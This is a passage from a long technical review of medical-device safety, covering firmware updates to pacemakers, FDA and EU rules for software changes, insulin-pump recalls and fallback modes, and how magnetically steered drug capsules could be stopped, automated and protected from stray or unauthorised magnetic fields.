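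3. In backup mode, the defibrillator treats any heart rate above 146 beats per minute with a shock.
4. She had atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that sometimes took her heart above 150 beats per minute but did not call for a shock.

The doctors had to infer the last step, because a defibrillator in backup mode does not record the heart's rhythm. They restored her settings, updated the firmware and sent her home.

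This was the first reported case, so the risk to any one patient is probably small. But almost three-quarters of the affected defibrillators had the same combination of new transmitter software and old firmware. The doctors who advised against updating in 2017 had weighed the risk of an attack against the risk of a failed update. They could hardly have known that a change to the transmitter software would make keeping the old firmware a risk too. Qian and colleagues want doctors to mention the possibility of unnecessary shocks when they discuss the firmware update with patients.

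### What patients make of the risk

In *Beyond Clinical Risk*, Thompson, Sweet and colleagues (2026) asked 2,666 people in the United States to imagine needing a pacemaker and to choose between two models. One was connected to the internet, which gave better care but left it open to hacking. The other was not connected. The researchers varied the size of the medical benefit, the likelihood of an attack, whether an attack threatened the patient's data or physical safety, and whether the information came from a doctor, the FDA or the manufacturer.

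They then told all participants to assume that they had the connected model and that someone had found a flaw in it. Participants could keep the connection or have a doctor switch it off, which would remove both the flaw and remote monitoring.

People's existing trust in their doctors strongly affected their first choice, as did a warning about physical harm rather than stolen data. The source of the information had no visible effect. Most people kept their first preference when they heard about the flaw. A longer, more detailed warning made them more confident in the device's security, especially if it came from a regulator.

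Participants made these hypothetical choices online, so real patients might behave differently. The experiment also did not offer a firmware update that could itself go wrong, which was the hard part of the decision in 2017. But if trust in the doctor matters this much, the low uptake of Abbott's update may reflect doctors' opinions of it more than patients'. The finding about long warnings is also a reason not to withhold information about an update to avoid alarming people.

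With most agents, the doctor and patient would not have a second conversation like this. A patient can agree to a pacemaker now and decide about its firmware later, but agreeing to an injection of DNA barrels means agreeing to everything they will do. The doctor would need to explain before the injection that nobody can correct the barrels afterwards.

### Changes after approval in US law

If a manufacturer wants to change the software of an approved Class III device in a way that affects safety or effectiveness, it normally has to file a supplement to its premarket approval, with evidence about the change, and wait for the FDA to approve it. It can report smaller changes once a year. For a device cleared through the 510(k) route, the manufacturer needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Otherwise it records its reasons for not seeking one and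 makes the change.

Woods and colleagues note that the FDA considers security updates routine and does not often review them separately. The agency did review Abbott's pacemaker firmware, presumably because a mistake in it could have stopped a patient's heart.

Supplements work well enough for software that changes once every few years, but they are awkward for machine-learning software, which a company may want to retrain every few months as it gathers data. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The company describes its future changes in the original application, and if the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes later without a supplement or a new 510(k). The device also has to be safe and effective without the changes.

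The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

- a list of the specific changes the company intends to make;
- the method for making and testing each change, including the data it will use and the results it must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

In August 2024 the agency also published draft guidance that extends the approach to other devices.

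A navigation system for magnetic capsules might use a neural network to find the capsule on X-ray images. In its plan, the company could commit to retraining the network on images from new hospitals. It would release the new version only if that version located the capsule to within half a millimetre in 99% of a fixed set of test images and did no worse than the old version in any group of patients. Otherwise, the old version would stay in use. The plan could not cover using a system approved for the brain to treat clots in the lungs, because that would be a new use.

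A plan for approving software changes in advance is only as reliable as the tests it uses. The ETH Zurich capsule's 95% success rate came from a model junction filled with water, and a company could keep improving its results in a model like that without making the capsule steer any better in a living artery. The FDA would approve the test years before seeing some of the software that passes it, so it should probably require data from patients or large animals.

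Some companies might not be able to use such a plan, because Congress wrote the rule for devices. If a capsule carrying tPA goes to drug reviewers, and a single drug application covers both the capsule and the magnets, changes to the steering software might have to follow the rules for drugs. Those rules allow a similar plan, called a comparability protocol, but companies mostly use it for manufacturing changes. A separate device application for the magnets would avoid the problem.

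Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a change to a learning system is not substantial if the provider specified it in advance and the first assessment covered it. This should allow planned retraining between versions, even though notified bodies will not certify software that keeps learning in use.

Under the 2022 law, makers of new devices that can connect to the internet must also monitor them for security flaws and provide patches. This rule would almost certainly cover a navigation system, but it would not cover a DNA barrel, which contains no software.

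### Updating the equipment outside the patient

Most of a magnetic agent's program is in the software that controls the coils. This software is far easier to change than a pacemaker's firmware because no patient depends on the coils between procedures. An engineer can install a new version overnight, test it on a model blood vessel in the morning and go back to the old version if something is wrong. If the update fails completely, the hospital has to postpone a treatment.

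Far fewer machines need the update, too. If 200 hospitals each had one navigation system, 200 installations would cover every patient treated from then on. Abbott's update required each of 465,000 people to visit a clinic, and two years later most of them had not received the update.

Makers of implants already prefer to fix the equipment outside the body where they can. In October 2018 the FDA warned that the devices clinics use to program Medtronic's heart implants did not properly check the network connection through which they downloaded software. An update fixed the problem by blocking these programming devices from that network (Menon, 2026, *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*). CyberScoop reported that the implants themselves needed no update.

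The drawback of central updating is that a bad version would affect every patient treated with it until somebody noticed, while a slow rollout gives the maker time to learn from the first few hundred cases. Hospitals could get much of the same protection by installing a new version at a few sites first.

The new software must also suit the agents it steers. Suppose a manufacturer makes its capsule 20% more magnetic. The same gradient now pulls the capsule 20% harder, so software written for the old capsule would push the new one too far to the side at a junction unless it could measure and correct the error in time. It could not do that in a fast artery. A similar mismatch between the versions of two parts of one system probably led to the woman's shocks. The mismatch should be easier to prevent here, because the hospital has both parts in the room before treatment starts. The software could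 read a code on the capsule's packaging and not run if the versions do not match, much as Abbott's programmer blocks updates to a defibrillator while the heart is racing.

Changing the software in the middle of a procedure would be unwise, since the coils might stop holding the capsule while the program restarted.

### When the program is in the material

A manufacturer cannot send new instructions to a DNA barrel, a BrainBot or a urea-powered bead. The light-programmed microrobots from Pennsylvania and Michigan can take new instructions after release, but so far only in laboratory dishes.

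Some electronic devices cannot be updated either. In 2019 the FDA warned of a security flaw in Medtronic's MiniMed insulin pumps that could have let someone else change the dose. Menon reports that no update could fix it, so the company recalled 11 models and patients waited for replacements. Replacement was possible only because patients could take the pumps off. An agent with a fault in its material cannot be updated and, in most cases, cannot be replaced.

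A new version of such an agent is in effect a new product for later patients. If the DNA barrel's locks opened too often in healthy tissue, the makers could lengthen them. The barrel would then be less sensitive and might miss some tumours, so regulators would reasonably want new laboratory tests and perhaps a new trial.

An agent that lasts minutes needs updates much less than a pacemaker that lasts ten years. Over ten years, batteries age, attackers find new methods, and the patient's heart changes. Suppose somebody discovers a serious flaw in a product once every five years on average. A patient with a ten-year implant would live through about two such discoveries. For a capsule that dissolves within an hour, the chance of a discovery during that hour is about one in 44,000.

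This is a good argument, and it is stronger when applied to all patients instead of one. Once the maker of a short-lived agent has corrected the design and stopped supplying the old version, every new patient gets the corrected one. Nobody goes on living with the old version, whereas three-quarters of Abbott's patients did. In this respect, a disposable agent is easier to keep up to date than a pacemaker.

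However, a device's short life protects patients only from flaws that take time to cause harm. A capsule that releases its drug in the wrong artery does its damage within minutes, long before anyone could write a fix and get it approved, which took Abbott a year. The fix also doesn't help patients treated before the flaw was discovered, so the maker has to find more of the faults before the first treatment than a pacemaker company does.

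Some agents can remain active or present in the body for days or longer, including the inhaled biohybrid microrobots, the radioactive iodine on the bladder beads and the iron oxide from a dissolved capsule. That gives a doctor time to discover a problem but no way to correct it.

Doctors can recover some flexibility by dividing the treatment. If a problem appears after the third of ten weekly doses, the doctor can change the batch or lower the dose for the remaining seven, or stop the treatment. This works for drugs whose effect builds up over weeks, such as many chemotherapies. It is of little use for a stroke, where the patient needs the whole dose of tPA within hours.

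## Stopping a device that is going wrong

A medical device that malfunctions should fall back to a safe state, the condition that does the least harm. A power saw's safe state is off, but some patients need their device running to stay alive.

A pacemaker therefore keeps pacing when its firmware detects a serious internal fault, but it drops most of its features and uses simple fixed settings, much as Abbott's pacemakers did during their three-minute updates. Even these settings can cause harm. In the safety mode of Boston Scientific's pacemakers, the electrodes also pick up electrical signals from the chest muscles. The firmware may count these signals as heartbeats and withhold a pulse the patient needs.

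When an insulin pump goes wrong, it usually suspends delivery. Too much insulin can make a person unconscious within an hour or two, while too little normally takes several hours to become dangerous. But pumps use only fast-acting insulin, so a few hours after a pump stops, its user has almost none left and can develop diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. Stopping is safe only if somebody notices in time and restarts the pump or injects insulin by hand.

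### Pumps that stopped without good reason

In November 2026 the FDA announced that Tandem Diabetes Care was recalling some of its Mobi insulin pumps because of false blockage alarms. Pumps typically detect a blocked tube from a rise in pressure. These pumps sounded the alarm when nothing was blocking the flow, then stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment. By October 28 Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem, according to Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps Over False Occlusion Alarms* (2026). The FDA classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category.

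The detector was wrong, but the pump stopped as intended. Stopping makes sense when the tube is really blocked, because the trapped insulin could enter the body all at once when the tube clears. After a false alarm, the harm depends on how quickly the user reacts. Someone who sleeps through an alarm at 2 a.m. and wakes at 8 goes six hours without insulin. A pump could restart itself after a few minutes to see whether the alarm returns, but if the blockage was real, each attempt would trap more insulin.

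Tandem had already had trouble with a different false alarm in its Mobi pump. According to an FDA notice, some versions of the software wrongly detected a fault in the motor that vibrates to alert the user, and the pump then stopped delivering insulin. The problem affected more than 17,700 pumps, and Tandem had reported four serious injuries by November 4, 2025, according to MedTech Dive. A software update corrected it. In another 2025 recall, faulty speakers in Tandem's t:slim X2 pumps also stopped insulin delivery, and the FDA notice lists 59 injuries.

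An insulin pump can deliver insulin without its vibration motor or speaker. If either fails, though, the pump might not be able to warn its user about the next fault, which is a reason to stop it. But stopping the pump is certain to cut off the user's insulin, while the danger it avoids may never arise. Continuing delivery at a low preset rate while showing a warning on the user's phone might often do less harm.

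### Leaks that raised no alarm

The Omnipod 5, made by Insulet, is a small disposable insulin pump that sticks to the skin and lasts up to three days. In March 2026 Insulet began recalling pods that might have a small tear in their internal tubing, which lets insulin leak inside the pod instead of reaching the user. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026), the leak may not trigger an alarm, and users should not rely on alarms alone to detect a problem. By April 17 Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths.

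The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 ACE Pump* (2026) puts the recall at 1,240,115 pods and describes two warnings a user might get. If enough insulin leaks onto the electronics to cause a short circuit, the pod sounds a hazard alarm and stops. The second warning is triggered by high glucose rather than by the leak itself. If glucose stays high, the automatic doses may reach the maximum the system allows, and the system then alerts the user to check.

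Closed-loop control can hide a small leak for a while. If a pod loses a third of its insulin, the software can roughly compensate by delivering one and a half times as much. If it loses two thirds, the software has to deliver three times as much and is more likely to reach its dosing limit. The limit exists mainly to prevent overdoses, but reaching it is also the best chance of noticing an underdose in this case. Software that adds up recent doses will presumably also count leaked insulin as if it were in the body, and may therefore hold back further doses.

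A second recall followed in May, this time for a tear in the tubing just above the skin. Users might notice wetness, the smell of insulin, or nothing at all, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall: Insulet Removes Omnipod Pods*. Insulet had reported 24 serious injuries by May 20.

The injury counts for the Mobi and the Omnipod are not a fair comparison of the two faults. A pod lasts three days and a Mobi lasts years, and both counts depend on what users tell the manufacturer. Silent failures are probably undercounted more than those that sound an alarm, because a user with a silent leak may blame high blood sugar on a heavy meal and never report it.

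### What regulators ask of closed-loop insulin systems

The FDA regulates many closed-loop insulin systems as three interoperable parts: a glucose sensor, dosing software and a pump. Each part has its own rule, and compatible parts from different companies can work together. A clearance letter from the FDA (2025) classifies the Mobi as a Class II "alternate controller enabled" pump, which means it accepts commands from separate dosing software. RegDataLab's *510(k) K253074* explains that such a pump has to communicate reliably and securely with outside devices.

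Under the rule for these pumps, manufacturers must also show that the pump detects hazards such as blockages within a clinically relevant time. A more sensitive detector makes this easier but raises more false alarms, so a manufacturer that focuses on avoiding missed blockages could end up with the Mobi's problem. Treatment must stay safe if the connection to the dosing software fails. The pump must also record critical events, which helps investigators work out which part was at fault.

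An insulin pump can keep delivering insulin after its automatic control is switched off. After a fault in Tandem's dosing software in 2025, users were told to switch off automatic control and keep using the pump, according to an FDA recall record covering 85 pumps. The pump then followed the insulin schedule already programmed for that user, without adjusting it to glucose readings. This is a much better fallback than stopping delivery, provided the pump itself still works.

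An international standard, IEC 60601-1-10, covers physiologic closed-loop controllers more broadly, including those in automated ventilators. It requires the manufacturer to limit what the controller can command, detect when the loop is no longer working properly, and define a fallback mode for that case. The manufacturer chooses the fallback, which is sensible because a pacemaker and an insulin pump need very different ones.

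A navigation system for a magnetic capsule would probably fall outside this standard, because it tracks the capsule and not the patient. Its manufacturer could still use the same method of limiting the output, detecting failures and choosing a fallback. Choosing a fallback is difficult because no state of the magnets is clearly safe for a capsule in moving blood.

### What "stop" could mean for an agent

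An operator who wants to stop an agent might try to stop pushing it, keep it from releasing its drug, hold it in place or destroy it.

Switching off the magnets stops the pushing, but the blood keeps moving the agent. Arteries narrow as they branch, so blood would carry an ETH Zurich capsule onwards until it stuck. Veins widen towards the heart, so an agent in a vein might not stick until it had passed through the heart and reached the narrow vessels of the lungs. The capsule in *Robust Autonomous Control of a Magnetic Millirobot in In Vitro Cardiac Flow* is plastic, 2.8 millimetres wide and 7.4 millimetres long, with a neodymium magnet inside. So far it has moved only through a model of the right side of the heart. If the magnets lost power while it was in a real heart, blood would probably sweep it into an artery of the lung, where it would not dissolve.

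An operator can stop a drug's release only if it depends on something the operator supplies. The drug in the heart capsule diffuses into the surrounding fluid through seven holes, each 0.3 millimetres wide, that nobody can close. The ETH capsule releases most of its drug when heated, but Landers and colleagues note that some also diffuses out slowly without heating. Switching off the heat therefore slows the release but does not stop it.

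To hold the device in place, the magnetic pull must be stronger than the push of the blood. Landers and colleagues used gradients of up to 0.5 tesla per metre in the test where the ETH capsule withstood a flow of 21.2 centimetres per second. Their larger magnets can produce twice that gradient. With it, the capsule could withstand about 42 centimetres per second if the roughly linear trend in the test continued, but only about 30 if drag rose with the square of the speed. The researchers used 37 centimetres per second as a typical speed in the internal carotid artery, which supplies much of the brain, so it is unclear whether the magnets could hold the capsule there. The faster flow at the peak of each pulse would make holding it harder.

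A capsule held in place obstructs the vessel. At 1.69 millimetres wide, it fills 71% of the cross-section of a vessel 2 millimetres across. Holding the capsule also requires electrical power, so holding cannot be the fallback for a power failure.

Slowing the blood first could make holding more practical. In the liver experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, a balloon catheter cut the flow by almost 80%. The same reduction in the carotid would leave a speed of about 8 centimetres per second, well below the magnets' limit. Doctors already use balloon catheters this way when removing clots from the brain's arteries, but the brain can tolerate reduced flow for only a limited time.

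These options are mostly unavailable for agents a few micrometres wide or smaller. Magnets cannot hold them against the flow of blood, and a DNA barrel cannot receive a command to close. Doctors could perhaps kill a bacterial agent with antibiotics, much as some cell therapies can be switched off with a drug, but this would take hours and would not remove any drug the bacteria had carried.

### Dissolving the ETH Zurich capsule

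Landers and colleagues propose destroying their capsule as a "safety mechanism" if it goes somewhere it shouldn't. They would apply a 20-millitesla magnetic field that alternates 510,000 times a second. The magnetisation of the capsule's iron oxide nanoparticles reverses with the field but lags slightly behind it, and this lag turns magnetic energy into heat. The heat melts the gelatin, and the capsule falls apart within 40 seconds.

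So far the evidence for this comes from laboratory bench tests. The researchers measured the particles' heating in an instrument and used a thermal camera to record a capsule dissolving. When they treated a human blood clot in a model artery, they dissolved the capsule by warming the water to 41°C for two minutes rather than by using the particles to generate heat. In a model of very small vessels, they warmed the water to 40°C for 30 seconds. These tests suggest that mild heat releases the drug, but they don't show that a magnetic field could supply the heat inside a patient's head.

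Scaling up the heating to a person could be dangerous. A rapidly alternating field drives electric currents through tissue, and these heat it directly. At distance r from the centre of a uniform field, the strength of the induced electric field is

E = πfBr

where f is the frequency and B the magnetic field. For a head 18 centimetres wide, the experiment's settings give about 2,900 volts per metre near the surface. Assuming an average conductivity of 0.25 siemens per metre, this would heat the tissue by roughly 0.27°C per second, or 11°C in 40 seconds, which would burn the patient. The developers would have to confine the field to a small region or use a weaker or slower one. A weaker or slower field would take longer to melt the capsule, and flowing blood would carry away some of the heat in the meantime.

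The low melting point might also cause a capsule to release its drug on the way to the target. Water at 40°C was enough to dissolve the capsules, and a severe infection can raise a patient's temperature that high without any magnetic field.

Even if the heating works perfectly, destroying the capsule releases its drug on the spot, and the potential harm depends on the drug. The capsule holds about 2.5 microlitres, and the researchers mixed in tPA at 9 milligrams per millilitre, so one capsule contains about 23 micrograms. The maximum standard dose for a stroke is 90 milligrams, about 4,000 times as much. Releasing one capsule of tPA into the wrong branch would therefore probably do little harm, and dissolving the capsule could reopen a vessel it had blocked. Doxorubicin damages healthy cells, so an operator would have a harder choice between leaving the vessel blocked and releasing the drug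 there.

Dissolving the capsule may not clear the vessel completely either. In the small-vessel model, Landers and colleagues deliberately reduced the flow by using a rotating field to gather nanoparticles from several dissolved capsules. Particles from one capsule might wash away without that field, but the same material can block small vessels under some conditions.

### Too fast for an operator

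Tests in a model of a patient's brain arteries show how little time there would be to correct a mistake. Landers and colleagues released capsules into fluid moving at 37 centimetres per second and steered them into three branches. In the pig tracking test, which involved no steering, they took 30 X-ray images a second. The table compares the corresponding times with a person's reaction time and the time the capsule takes to dissolve.

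| Event | Time | X-ray images at 30 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule enters the anterior cerebral artery | 53 milliseconds | 1 or 2 |
| Capsule enters the lower branch of the middle cerebral artery | 67 milliseconds | 2 |
| Capsule enters the upper branch of the middle cerebral artery | 100 milliseconds | 3 |
| Person reacts to a simple visual signal | about 250 milliseconds | 7 or 8 |
| Capsule passes through a pig's head arteries | 1.23 seconds | 37 |
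| Capsule dissolves | up to 40 seconds | 1,200 |

The capsule moves about 1.2 centimetres between images and about 9 centimetres before a person can react to a wrong turn. All three journeys in the model took less than half that reaction time. A faster camera would not help much, because most of the delay comes from the operator's reaction time. The real delay would be longer than 250 milliseconds, since the operator also has to recognise the mistake and choose a new direction, and the coils need time to change their current.

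The pig test seems to allow more time to react. In 1.23 seconds, an alert operator might manage one correction, but only if the mistake came early. The researchers also showed the capsule's position on a map of the pig's vessels at 15 images a second. At that rate, a capsule moving as it did in the brain model could reach the anterior cerebral artery before the second image appeared.

The capsule takes at least 30 times as long to dissolve as it does to make its whole journey through the pig's head, so dissolving cannot prevent a wrong turn. The capsule would lodge in the wrong branch before it dissolved. Dissolving would then treat the blockage, but it would also release the drug there.

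### Software that steers

Landers and colleagues themselves call for automated navigation to make the system less dependent on its operator. The heart-model experiment used such software. A person outlined the passage on an image and chose the start and end points. The software then planned a route that stayed at least 5 millimetres from the walls and did not change during the run. A neural network located the capsule 18 times a second in images from a camera above the model.

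The software keeps the capsule on its route by comparing the capsule's actual motion with the motion the magnets should have produced. It treats the difference as a push from the fluid and adds a force to cancel it. The typical error was 0.49 millimetres in still fluid and stayed below 2 millimetres when the flow pulsed at up to 10 centimetres per second. More conventional controllers became unstable or lost the route under some of these conditions.

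The control is impressive, but the capsule was fairly slow. At 10 centimetres per second, the fluid moves less than 6 millimetres between two position readings, which is less than the capsule's length. At the speed in the carotid artery, it would move about 2 centimetres. The camera could also see the capsule directly, whereas in a patient the software would have to work with X-ray images. The researchers mention earlier learned controllers that coped with flows of 6 to 10 millimetres per second, so the field has made real progress, but blood in arteries still moves several times faster than the fluid in this test.

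Other groups use reinforcement learning, in which the software learns to steer by trial and error, in this case in a simulation. Until recently training was slow, and one earlier project needed up to ten days. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, cut training to less than ten minutes by simulating 4,096 artificial blood vessels at once. The trained program uses the robot's state, its target and images of its surroundings to choose a movement command, which other software converts into a magnetic field. It steered two real microrobots, one made from pollen and one shaped like a helix, through channels and around moving obstacles that were not in its training.

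Sun and colleagues train the program with a score that has three parts. The first adds points for reaching the target and subtracts them for hitting something. The second rewards each step towards the target, which speeds up learning. The third rewards smooth movement and distance from obstacles, and it reduced the variation between successive commands by at least a third.

Such a score contains no measure of harm to a patient, so a designer would have to add one or impose limits from outside. In the simulation, a collision ends the attempt and the program starts again, but after a collision in an artery the capsule is still in the patient, and somebody needs a plan for what to do next. The program would have to practise recovering from mistakes as well as avoiding them.

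If training takes only minutes, a hospital might be able to prepare a program for one patient's vessels from a scan taken that morning. Notified bodies assess only software that no longer changes, so the manufacturer would probably need approval for the training method itself, much as in a predetermined change control plan.

Some planners need no training. *Microrobot Vascular Parkour* (2025) describes one that calculates paths geometrically and avoids moving obstacles in real time. Sun and colleagues argue that conventional planners often depend on a complete map and can be too slow if they must keep recalculating the route. However, a patient's brain arteries are usually easy to map beforehand, so needing a map seems less of a problem there than in unmapped surroundings.

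Better software cannot make up for propulsion that is too weak. Drotleff, Tovey and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Autonomous Microrobot Navigation and Intervention in Simulated Blood Capillaries*, trained simulated robots to follow a chemical signal through a network of capillaries filled with moving red blood cells. They varied the robots' size and swimming speed and found a "forbidden regime", in which blood flow and random motion overcame the robots' propulsion. Designers can use these results to rule out robots that no program could control, ideally before spending years building them.

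### What is left for a person to decide

In a fast artery, a person can supervise the capsule only before it leaves the catheter and after it has stopped. Before release, the doctor can approve the route and set limits, such as a maximum blood speed or a list of branches the capsule must not enter. The software should block the release if a measurement is outside those limits. The limits are like the cap on automatic insulin doses, except that they have to be applied before the capsule is released.

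The software also needs a fallback for the journey. Suppose it cannot detect the capsule in two consecutive images just before a junction. If the magnets switched off, the blood flow would determine which branch the capsule entered. Keeping the planned gradient would probably give it a better chance of entering the right one, so the steering should continue at its preset values, as a pacemaker does. The heating should stay off, like an insulin pump, until a person has confirmed where the capsule is. The two functions need separate fallbacks because a single emergency stop would switch off the steering as well as the heating.

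Once the capsule has stopped, the doctor has time to look at the images and decide whether to dissolve it. If it is in the wrong branch, the decision depends on the drug, how much of the vessel the capsule blocks and whether a catheter could reach it. The doctor can also decide not to send another. Each capsule carries 23 micrograms of tPA, so delivering one milligram would take about 44 capsules. This could give the doctor many chances to stop the treatment, but sending that many capsules might be impractical in an emergency.

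Before switching on the heat, the doctor should confirm the capsule's position on a fresh X-ray image, preferably from a second angle, rather than rely on the navigation software alone. If the software mistakes a shadow for the capsule, it could report that the capsule has reached the correct branch when it is somewhere else, just as an Omnipod can record a dose that leaked into its own casing.

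## Accidental and unauthorised commands

Unintended signals can also make a device malfunction. In 2024 Abbott warned that stray electromagnetic fields could switch some of its leadless pacemakers into the wrong operating mode.

### Pacemakers that switched mode

Abbott's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024) covered about 12,000 Aveir VR pacemakers running one version of the firmware. Interference could switch them into an emergency mode, which paces at 70 beats per minute with unusually strong pulses, or into a mode for MRI scans, which ignores natural beats and paces at a fixed 85 beats per minute. Doctors use the MRI mode because a pacemaker can mistake a scanner's fields for heartbeats.

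Four patients noticed a faster heartbeat, and doctors found the change in 13 others who had no symptoms. The strong pulses also drain the battery. Each month in either mode uses about 8% of the pacemaker's life, so a new one would last only about 13 months. Doctors replaced two pacemakers that had run down early. Abbott knew of no permanent harm.

The true number of affected patients was probably higher than 17. The Aveir had no remote monitoring, so a doctor could confirm the change only in the clinic, using a programmer. If a pacemaker switched mode the day after a check-up and the patient came back six months later, the device would already have used nearly half of its life.

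New firmware fixed the fault, which had not appeared in any updated pacemaker by the time of the notice. The pacemaker keeps its normal settings during the download, unlike the models Abbott updated in 2017. Sachdev, Shanker and colleagues (2024), writing for the Heart Rhythm Society, strongly recommended the update and advised against replacing pacemakers as a precaution.

A later Aveir fault involved a routine test in which the doctor weakens the pacemaker's pulses until the heart stops responding to them. Abbott's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2026) warns that if the radio link drops in and out, the pacemaker may not receive the command to end the test. The pulses may then stay too weak until the link breaks completely.

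A time limit might have solved the second problem, but checking the sender's identity would not have, since the lost command came from the right person. A time limit would also suit a magnetic agent, whose heating field could switch off unless the operator keeps holding down a button.

### How security became part of safety

Between June 2013 and January 2025, the FDA issued 18 warnings about security flaws in medical devices and related systems. Menon lists 17 of them as high severity, though the FDA knew of no injuries or deaths. A 2019 warning was about Medtronic defibrillators whose radio link had no encryption and no way to check who was sending commands.

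Brennan (2018) reported in *FDA Warns of Cyber Vulnerability in Medtronic Implantable Cardiac Devices* that the network flaw in Medtronic's programmers could have let an outsider change an implant during surgery or a follow-up visit. At the time, the US health department's inspector general was urging the FDA to give security more weight in its reviews.

Congress made this a legal duty in December 2022, when it added section 524B to the main US law on drugs and devices. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines a "cyber device" as one that includes software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to security threats. The manufacturer must:

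- submit a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing flaws after the device is on sale;
- patch known flaws on a regular schedule, and critical ones as soon as possible;
- give the FDA a list of the device's software components, including open-source ones.

The FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026), is not binding. It treats security as part of a device's safety and effectiveness, and recommends strong cryptographic checks on the source of commands. Where an unauthorised command could cause harm, it suggests requiring a physical action as well, such as pressing a switch.

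The guidance interprets "can connect to the internet" broadly enough to include a USB port that engineers use briefly for servicing. The maker of a magnetic navigation system therefore could not avoid the law just by keeping the system off the hospital's network.

However, the law may have a gap for agents that carry drugs. Section 524B lists the device applications it applies to, and the list does not include licence applications for biological products. If one such licence application covered both a tPA capsule and its magnets, the legal duties might not apply to the magnets, and the FDA's guidance would cover them only as a recommendation. A separate device application would avoid the problem, as it would for planned software changes.

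### Implants that respond to any magnet

A pacemaker's firmware can reject a command that lacks the right credentials. A magnetic particle has no processor to check credentials, so it responds to any field of suitable strength and direction, whatever the source.

Doctors already use programmable shunts, implants that drain excess fluid from the brain through a valve. The doctor adjusts the valve's opening pressure by holding a magnetic tool against the skin. Allin, Czosnyka and colleagues noted in *In vitro hydrodynamic properties of the Miethke proGAV hydrocephalus shunt* (2006) that magnetic fields of around 30 to 40 millitesla could accidentally reset almost all the adjustable designs of the time.

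Phones, headphones and cordless drills also contain magnets, and the FDA's *Magnetic Field Interference with Programmable CSF Shunts* suggests keeping such products at least two inches (five centimetres) from a programmable shunt valve. On one psychiatric ward, a patient's valve setting kept changing even though staff repeatedly corrected it. *Maladjustment of pressure settings of a programmable shunt valve* (Licht, Weisser and Schloegl, 2022) traced the changes to the ward's electromagnetic door locks.

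MRI scanners cause far more changes. *Magnetic resonance imaging-related programmable ventriculoperitoneal shunt valve setting changes occur often* (2021) examined 210 scans of patients with shunts and found that 56.7% changed the valve's setting. A review by Rathod, Kalasauskas and colleagues (2026), *The effect of magnetic interference by magnetic resonance imaging*, put the average rate at 47% for 1.5-tesla scanners. But the review combined data from patients and laboratory tests, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 97%, so the average is of little use.

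The design of the valve matters much more. Newer valves have a mechanical lock that the doctor's tool releases. Holmgren, Nilsson and Zsigmond (2022), in *Evaluation of MRI-resistance of the Codman Certas Plus shunt valve in vivo*, found that one such valve kept its setting in all 68 MRI scans at 3 tesla. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%, but that is a great improvement over older valves.

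Designers can lock a valve because it has to move only when a doctor adjusts it. A steerable agent has to respond to the magnetic field for the whole procedure, so they cannot lock it in the same way. They can make it respond only to an unusual field, such as the rapidly alternating one that heats the ETH Zurich capsule. This should prevent many accidents, but it would not stop somebody who had the equipment and knew the right settings.

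Navigation magnets could also disturb other implants. The ETH system steers at about 30 millitesla, strong enough to reset some older shunt valves. Many pacemakers and defibrillators change their behaviour near a magnet. Hospitals should ask about implants before a magnetic procedure, as they do before an MRI scan.

### How likely is an attack?

An attacker with their own equipment would have to bring powerful coils very close to the patient. In *Electromagnets Under the Table*, Schonewille, He and colleagues (2023) built eight electromagnets into an operating table and produced up to 47 millitesla at a distance of 12 centimetres. From more than a metre away, the same magnets would produce well under one millitesla. The attacker would also have to act while the agent was still in the body and able to respond. If the agent was a capsule that dissolves during the procedure, they would have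 to bring a large machine into a treatment room full of staff.

This is a convincing reason to worry more about accidents than about attackers with their own magnets, but it is less reassuring about attacks through the hospital's own navigation system, whose coils are already beside the patient. *Structured Learning for Electromagnetic Field Modeling and Real-Time Inversion* (2026) cites published work on procedures in the brain's blood vessels with remotely controlled magnets. Remote control could bring a specialist's skills to a distant hospital, but it also makes the treatment depend on a network connection.

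An attack can be dangerous even if the attacker never steers the capsule. Ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, has already forced hospitals to send patients elsewhere. If it disabled the coils while a capsule was in an artery, the result would be the same as a power failure.

Nobody can add an identity check to a particle, so the equipment and the room have to provide the protection. A hospital could disconnect the system from the network during local procedures and require someone at the bedside to hold down a switch while the magnets are on. Fixed electrical limits on the coils would help even if the software were compromised. They would not prevent every dangerous movement, since a normal gradient can push a capsule into the wrong branch.

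Designers should consider measures against accidental and unauthorised commands early. Elgabry, Nesbeth and colleagues (2025), in *BAKE*, studied the security of swallowable electronic devices and found that general standards for medical devices often lag behind this technology. Magnetic agents differ even more from the devices those standards describe.

### An MRI scan after treatment

A patient who has received magnetic agents may later need an MRI scan, perhaps at a hospital where the staff don't know about the treatment. A stroke patient could need one the next day, because doctors usually check for bleeding with another brain scan about 24 hours after giving tPA.

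A typical hospital scanner has a main field of 1.5 or 3 tesla, 50 to 100 times as strong as the ETH steering field. As COMPAMED's *Instrument for deep and convoluted blood vessel networks* explains, this field is uniform inside the tunnel, so it can turn a magnetic object but not pull it. The scanner's imaging coils add only weak gradients, which keep changing direction during a scan, so their pulls largely cancel out.

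An MRI scanner's magnetic pull is strongest near the mouth of the tunnel, where the main field rises steeply. The patient passes through this region on the way in and out. In *Using the fringe field of a clinical MRI scanner enables robotic navigation*, Azizi, Tremblay and colleagues (2019) used the field outside the tunnel to guide instruments through blood vessels.

The table compares how fast a gradient could pull loose beads through still fluid, using the same magnetisation and viscosity as the earlier steering table. Near the tunnel, it uses 7.2 tesla per metre, the highest gradient Medtronic allows for patients with its Strata shunt valves.

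| Source of the gradient | Gradient | Bead of 10 µm radius | 1 µm radius | 100 nm radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH steering magnets | 1 T/m | 630 µm/s | 6 µm/s | 0.06 µm/s |
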